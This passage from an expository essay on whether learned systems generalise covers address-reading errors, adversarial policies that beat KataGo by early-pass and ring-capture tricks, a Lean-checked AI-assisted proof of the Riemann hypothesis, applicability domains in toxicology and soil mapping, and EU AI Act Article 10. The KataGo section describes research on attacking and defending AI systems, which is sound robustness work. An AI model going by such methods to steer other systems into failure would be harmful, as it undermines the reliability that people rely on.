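points. This is zero when w is about 12.6 percent, so Mathematica is ahead if more than about one function in eight has no elementary integral. For complicated functions the share is far higher. The calculation counts "no answer" as a correct response, which is generous to Mathematica, since a program may also stop because it has failed to find an integral that exists.

### Redefining "reasonable" after a failure

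A claim about all reasonable inputs is easy to protect if its defenders can decide after testing which inputs were reasonable. Suppose a machine that reads addresses makes 60 mistakes on 1,000 envelopes, and 40 of those mistakes are on the 50 envelopes addressed in pencil. If its makers exclude pencilled addresses as unreasonable, its accuracy rises from 94 percent to 97.9 percent, although the machine hasn't changed and will still receive letters addressed in pencil. Excluding the remaining mistakes in the same way would raise the score to 100 percent and leave the claim with no content.

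Narrowing a claim after a failure can be honest. If a clerk can remove the pencilled envelopes before they reach the machine, a claim about addresses in ink is useful. The makers should test the narrower claim on new envelopes, because they drew the boundary after seeing where the mistakes were, and they have to stop making the wider claim. Davis's restatement of the integration result meets this last condition, since it describes the tested functions and omits the claim to beat Mathematica at integration in general.

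### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of a universal claim because its rules fix in advance which positions are legal. The chess example involved boards that can't occur in a game, but a Go program that loses from a position it reached by legal moves has failed on a reasonable input.

KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it. These attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see its parameters.

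The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead at possible moves. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. In most human games, the players would agree to remove the attacker's hopeless stones before counting, so a Go player could fairly dismiss these wins as a quirk of scoring. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

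They trained a new attacker against the modified program, and this one won by capturing stones. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

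Amateurs can beat this attacker, so it doesn't win by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90 percent of the time. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Others have used ring attacks against several Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

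KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the defended program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network, which applies small filters across the board, in case the filters caused the weakness.

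| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent came from an attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, while the other four attacks used rings. People find the variations in the rings slight and no harder to defend against, but training against one variation gave KataGo little protection against the next.

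The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and the attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 search steps won only 4 percent at 4,096. But the final attacker from those rounds still won 42 percent at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

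KataGo's record in ordinary games still supports the claim that it beats opponents who play normally, but the attacks disprove the claim that it beats people from every position it can reach. They also show that builders can't ignore a region just because it rarely came up in training, if someone else has a reason to steer the program into it.

### Proofs that no corpus contained

Other evidence suggests that learned systems can go far beyond their training examples. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics have been solved with AI since September 2026. Nobody had found solutions to these problems before, so no training corpus contained them.

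The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It states that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude.

According to Alpöge's announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov for a related problem, which uses a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and suggested that the chain should have length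 √X for a sum of length X.

The proof shows that a learned system can succeed on inputs for which its corpus has no solved examples. Claude presumably learned from a great deal of related mathematics, perhaps including Stepanov's argument, but using old ideas to solve a problem that had been open for 167 years is generalisation by any ordinary standard. A held-out test couldn't have shown beforehand that Claude would succeed.

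A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate without the failures. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis by August, though it improved a known bound on how many of the Riemann zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, says people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for, in reply to the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly on famous problems that happen to suit it. That makes selection a weaker explanation for the improved bound, though this is still a single problem.

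The problem also had an answer, and finding a proof of a true statement doesn't show that a system would recognise a statement that has no proof. If a model searches for a month and returns nothing, the user can't tell whether no proof exists or the model failed to find one, much like someone whose integration program has found no integral.

### What the proof checker adds

People trust the Riemann proof mainly because a computer can check it, not because of Claude's record. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing such proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms. The kernel doesn't learn from examples, so it has no training corpus that could have gaps.

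The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes checks with several independent programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere.

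A checker confirms that a proof proves the theorem as written, but that theorem may not be the one people meant. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two other tools therefore confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, but people can know it's correct without understanding it.

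If only one in a thousand of a model's attempted proofs were correct, a sound checker would still reject the other 999. A better model would find more proofs, but the accepted ones would be no more reliable. *LeanMarathon* (2026) treats the machine-checked version of an AI-discovered proof, rather than the prose version, as the guarantee of correctness. Its system formalised seven theorems from two AI-assisted research papers in Lean without using "sorry", the word that marks a missing step.

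Go also has a perfect checker, since the rules determine who has won. But a Go program must choose its moves before the game can be scored, whereas a system can withhold a proof until a checker has accepted it. Search lets the program partly check a move before playing it, which lowered the attackers' win rates but did not remove the weakness.

Builders can also limit a learned program to decisions that can't make the result wrong, such as choosing the order of the variables in cylindrical algebraic decomposition. A poor order wastes time, but the user can rely on the result for every input on which the algorithm finishes.

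Few tasks outside mathematics and programming offer this kind of protection. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof also doesn't extend far beyond those fields. When answers are hard to check, builders can at least state which inputs their evidence covers.

### Stating the domain in advance

Toxicologists use statistical models to predict from a chemical's structure whether it is harmful. In 2004, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging such models for regulatory use. A model should have a defined quantity to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, a mechanistic explanation.

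The simplest way to define the domain is to record the range of each property in the training data. A model built from molecules with weights between 50 and 300 would then not apply to one that weighs 500. But the training data may not cover every combination of values within those ranges. If all its heavy molecules dissolve poorly in water, a heavy molecule that dissolves well can be within every range and still be unlike any of them. Similar molecules can also differ greatly in toxicity, just as exp(x²) and 2x · exp(x²) differ in whether they have an elementary integral. This is one reason to ask for a mechanism as well as a domain.

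Environmental scientists have a similar problem when they map something like soil carbon across the world from measurements that cluster in a few countries. In 2021 Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed marking the "area of applicability" on such maps. Their method puts the predictors, such as rainfall and temperature, on a common scale and gives more weight to those that matter more to the model. It then computes a dissimilarity index for each new place:

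DI = (distance to the nearest training site) / (average distance between training sites)

These are distances between predictor values, not distances on the ground. Suppose the distances between three training sites are 3, 4 and 5, so the average is 4. A new place at a distance of 1 from its nearest training site has an index of 1/4 = 0.25, and one at a distance of 5 has an index of 5/4 = 1.25.

The cut-off comes from calculating the index for each training site as if it were new. A and B are each 3 from their nearest neighbour, which gives 0.75, and C is 4 from its nearest, which gives 1. The cut-off is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which here is 1. The place with an index of 0.25 is therefore inside the area of applicability, and the place with 1.25 is outside.

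The builders hold out sites in the same way when they measure the model's error. Inside the area, new places are at least as similar to the training sites as the held-out sites were, so the measured error is a reasonable estimate. This gives premise 4 some support within a stated region, provided that the predictors include whatever affects soil carbon. If soil carbon also depends on how people farmed the land centuries ago, and no predictor records this, two places can have an index of zero but very different soils.

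Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems trained on data, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Providers must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

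The Act, passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Whether Article 10 already binds a provider therefore depends on whether that amendment is in force.

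Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes it harder for a provider to redefine the reasonable inputs after a failure, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that advertises a speech recogniser for job interviews throughout Ireland can't easily answer a complaint from an applicant in Donegal by saying it only meant the system for Dublin accents. But the article gives no method for finding a gap that nobody has thought of, and people can still argue about what counts as "sufficiently representative" data.
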